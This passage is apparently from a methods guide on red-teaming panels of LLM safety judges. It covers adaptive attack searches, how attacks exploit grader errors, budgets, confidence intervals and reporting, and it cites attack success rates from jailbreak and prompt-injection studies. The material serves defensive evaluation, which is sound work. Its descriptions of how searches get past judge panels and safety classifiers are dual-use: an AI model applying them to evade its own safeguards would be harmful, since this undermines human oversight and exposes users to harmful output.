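The main test should give the attacker the same feedback that the product gives its users, even if that is only an acceptance or a refusal. But yes-or-no feedback barely shows whether an attack is getting closer to success, and Nasr and colleagues found that it made their search method close to random guessing. They had another model rate each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the system's visible output. A low success rate with yes-or-no feedback may therefore mean only that the search had too little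 feedback to improve its attempts. Repeating the test with each judge's vote visible shows how much of the protection depends on hiding the votes.

When an attacker can see the judges' scores, the search objective also has to match the panel's approval rule. If all five judges must approve a text and four already do, a search that maximises the average score can keep raising those four scores without changing the fifth judge's verdict. Tramèr and colleagues warn that an attack can fail for this reason even if the search works perfectly. Their own attack on the three-model vote used an average and succeeded anyway, so the mismatch matters mainly as a possible explanation when an attack fails.

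A good test uses several kinds of search, since near copies of the same method add little. It also replays every attack that beat an individual judge. For each request, the tester counts a success if any method worked, because a real attacker can choose whichever one works. Skilled people should also attack the system, with full details of the defence. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers of a new defence also try to break it by hand, since they are often best placed to know its weaknesses.

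The attacking model may refuse to write attacks, which makes the target look safer. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. A model trained to write them still refused three times in the main experiment, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target. Testers should report the turns lost to refusals and replace them.

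The tester raises the budget until success stops rising, then restarts the searches from scratch to check that the limit is real. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, let through 13% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the maximum budget. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but they expected independent restarts to succeed more often. It also helps to run the same search on a deliberately weakened system, such as the panel with one judge removed. If the search fails there too, its failure against the full panel is weak evidence that the panel is secure.

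Finally, the tester should compare the panel with its best single judge at the same false refusal rate. Suppose a panel refuses 3% of harmless requests and lets through 30% of attacks, while its best judge refuses 1% and lets through 40%. If that judge's threshold were lowered until it also refused 3% of harmless requests, it might let through only 28% of attacks. The panel would then be a slightly worse defence that costs more to run. After the threshold changes, the attacker has to search again for attacks that get past the judge, with the same budget as against the panel. The tester should also use separate texts to choose the best judge, because choosing it from the test results would exaggerate how good it is.

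Some judges return only a yes or no, so they have no threshold to lower. Stricter instructions can serve the same purpose, as can asking the judge several times and requiring more approvals. Either change requires measuring false refusals again on text that resembles the product's ordinary traffic.

### Keeping the grader separate from the attack

A search that uses the grader's score as feedback will exploit the grader's mistakes as well as the system's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues saw this while testing a defence called StruQ. The attacker found that repeating a string many times raised its score, although this exposed no weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

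*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) shows how much the choice of grader can change a result. It trained an attacking model with one grader, StrongREJECT, and compared it with an untrained version of a similar attack. Both had 512 attempts at each of 40 new harmful requests. It then rescored the responses with the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training. Each cell gives the success rate of the trained attack, then the untrained one.

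| Target | Grader used in training | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Circuit Breakers | 72% and 25% | 60% and 50% |
| The same, with a detector | 57% and 20% | 35% and 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a detector | 65% and 30% | 70% and 65% |
| Model with latent adversarial training | 45% and 23% | 53% and 33% |
| Model with continuous adversarial training | 53% and 23% | 53% and 28% |

On the first target, a model trained with the Circuit Breakers defence, the trained attack's lead shrank from 47 points to 10, or only four requests. It shrank to 5 points on both targets with a detector and hardly changed on the last two targets. The paper's claim that the gains persist across most targets is true of their direction but not their size.

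On the first target, the trained attack's rate fell by 12 points while the untrained attack's rose by 25. Most of the change therefore came from the second grader counting more of the untrained attack's attempts as successes, which doesn't support the conclusion that the trained attack had mostly learned to fool StrongREJECT. Comparing two graders can reveal that a result is uncertain, but not which grader is right.

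That takes human labels, so one of the researchers labelled all 65 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged for the untrained attack on Circuit Breakers, without knowing which attack or target was involved. By those labels, the success rate on this set of requests was 11.7% rather than 36.7%. StrongREJECT had overstated success by a factor of about three, even though it was the stricter of the two graders. This fits the finding in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that automated graders do much worse on responses to attacks than on the texts their developers used to validate them.

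For the other attacks, the researchers labelled a sample and estimated the rest. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of flagged responses that the person confirmed as harmful, and $k$ the number of flagged responses to a particular request. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is

$$1-(1-\hat{p})^k$$

and the corrected success rate is the average of this chance over all the requests.

If $\hat{p}$ is 0.3, a request with one flagged response counts as 0.3 of a success, and a request with ten counts as 0.97. The second figure assumes the grader's mistakes are independent. If the ten flags are always either all correct or all wrong, the right figure is still 0.3. It is safer to have people confirm at least one harmful response for every request that counts as a success. The formula also ignores harmful responses the grader didn't flag, so people should label a random sample of the responses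 it passed.

Tests of panels also need a grader that is not one of the panel's own judges. When an attack gets through, most of those judges have already classified the text as harmless, so a judge reused as the grader will tend to record the successful attack as a failure. The panel will then look safer than it is. Models closely related to the judges may make the same error.

*ADVERSA* gets part of this right. Three models score each response separately, the median is the final score, and the attacker never sees the scores. But the three graders are also the three models under attack, so each one grades some of its own responses. People can also disagree about whether a response is harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) had three annotators check a subset of the grader's labels and settled their disagreements by majority vote.

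### What the numbers can support

Suppose a developer tries 50 attacks once each and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 50 trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 5.8%. For $n$ trials without a success, $3/n$ is a good approximation of this bound. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a success, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The bound applies only to attacks like those tested, so failed static attacks, however many, don't limit how often an adaptive attacker could succeed.

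When some attacks succeed, the report should give an interval. The usual textbook formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where it can produce an interval of zero width. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for this reason. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ trials succeeds, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

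with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. No success in 50 trials gives 0% to 7.1%. The upper end is higher than 5.8% because this interval allows for error in both directions. Owiredu-Ashley recorded 4 jailbreaks in 15 conversations, or 27%, which gives an interval from 11% to 52%. The 87% for *Composable Trust for Language Models* comes from just 30 scenarios with ten tries each, so its interval runs from 70% to 95%. That includes the 94% from the static test, so the apparent drop could be chance.

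These formulas assume independent trials, and repeated runs on the same request are usually not independent. *The Great Pretender* ran 1,000 prompts five times each and treated them as 5,000 trials. If success on one run had a correlation of 0.62 with success on another, as in the undefended tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the formula for the effective number of judges would make five runs equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and the 5,000 trials equivalent to about 1,400. Adding requests therefore narrows the interval much faster than repeating the same ones.

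A low success rate per attempt can also hide a high success rate for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. At 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. The developer who saw no success in 50 single attempts can't rule out a rate of 5.8%, at which that chance would be 99.7%.

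Real requests differ in difficulty, which lowers these figures. Suppose the average chance is still 2%, but half the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half can't succeed at all. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 49% of requests instead of 87%, and further attempts barely help. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, which lets a request's chance take any value between 0 and 1. For example, with parameters 0.5 and 24.5, which keep the average at 2%, the attacker succeeds on 56% of requests after 100 attempts.

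If attempts on each request are independent and equally likely to succeed, the simple formula gives an upper limit, because variation between requests lowers the result for a given average. An adaptive attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit. The most reliable approach is to give the attacker 100 attempts at each request and count the requests on which at least one succeeds, instead of extrapolating from a single attempt. Even with the same number of attempts, one attack may use far more computing than another because of the work it does between attempts.

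The choice of unit matters especially in contests. In the one that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard detector, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The contest gave prizes for short attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The share of submissions that succeed therefore depends as much on the attackers' behaviour as on the defence.

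### Reporting the result

A short report of a robustness test should cover:

- **System:** the judges and their versions, the voting rule, thresholds and instructions
- **Attacker:** what they knew, what they could observe, and whether they attacked the complete system
- **Effort:** the kinds of search, the number of queries and restarts, the hours people spent, and whether success was still rising at the end
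- **Success:** the definition, the unit (attempts or requests), the counts, and a 95% interval
- **Grading:** which graders the search used, which it never saw, and how many results people checked
- **Cost:** false refusals on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that look dangerous, with added delay and expense
- **Comparison:** the best single judge under the same budget and at the same false refusal rate
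- **Gaps:** anything the testers couldn't attack adaptively

Alotaibi and Ahmed follow the last point by naming the one defence for which they lacked the resources to run an adaptive attack. Publishing the attack code, or sharing it with vetted researchers, would also make results easier to compare. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found it hard to compare with earlier adaptive attacks because few had reproducible implementations.

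The two claims below are about the same panel. The panel, the tests and all the figures are invented. The first claim is weak:

> Our panel of five judges from different companies blocked all 50 jailbreaks we tried. An attacker would have to fool several independent models at once, so the system is secure.

Nobody adapted the 50 jailbreaks to the panel, and even for jailbreaks of that kind, the true success rate could be nearly 6% per attempt. The claim assumes that the judges are independent without measuring it, and it would be just as true of a system that refused everything. A sound claim is longer and less flattering:

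The panel accepts a text only if four of its five judges approve. Testers who knew this rule and the judges' instructions, but saw only the final decision, attacked the complete system with 200 harmful requests. They used three kinds of search and twelve paid specialists, with up to 500 queries per request. They obtained a harmful answer to 62 requests (31%, 95% interval 25% to 38%). A grader that the searches never saw flagged possible successes, and people confirmed every success counted. Under the same attacks and query limit, the best single judge let through 82 requests (41%, interval 34% to 48%), 10 percentage points more than the panel (interval 3 to 17). Both systems refused 2% of ordinary harmless requests. Success against the panel rose from 27% at 250 queries to 31% at 500, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better.
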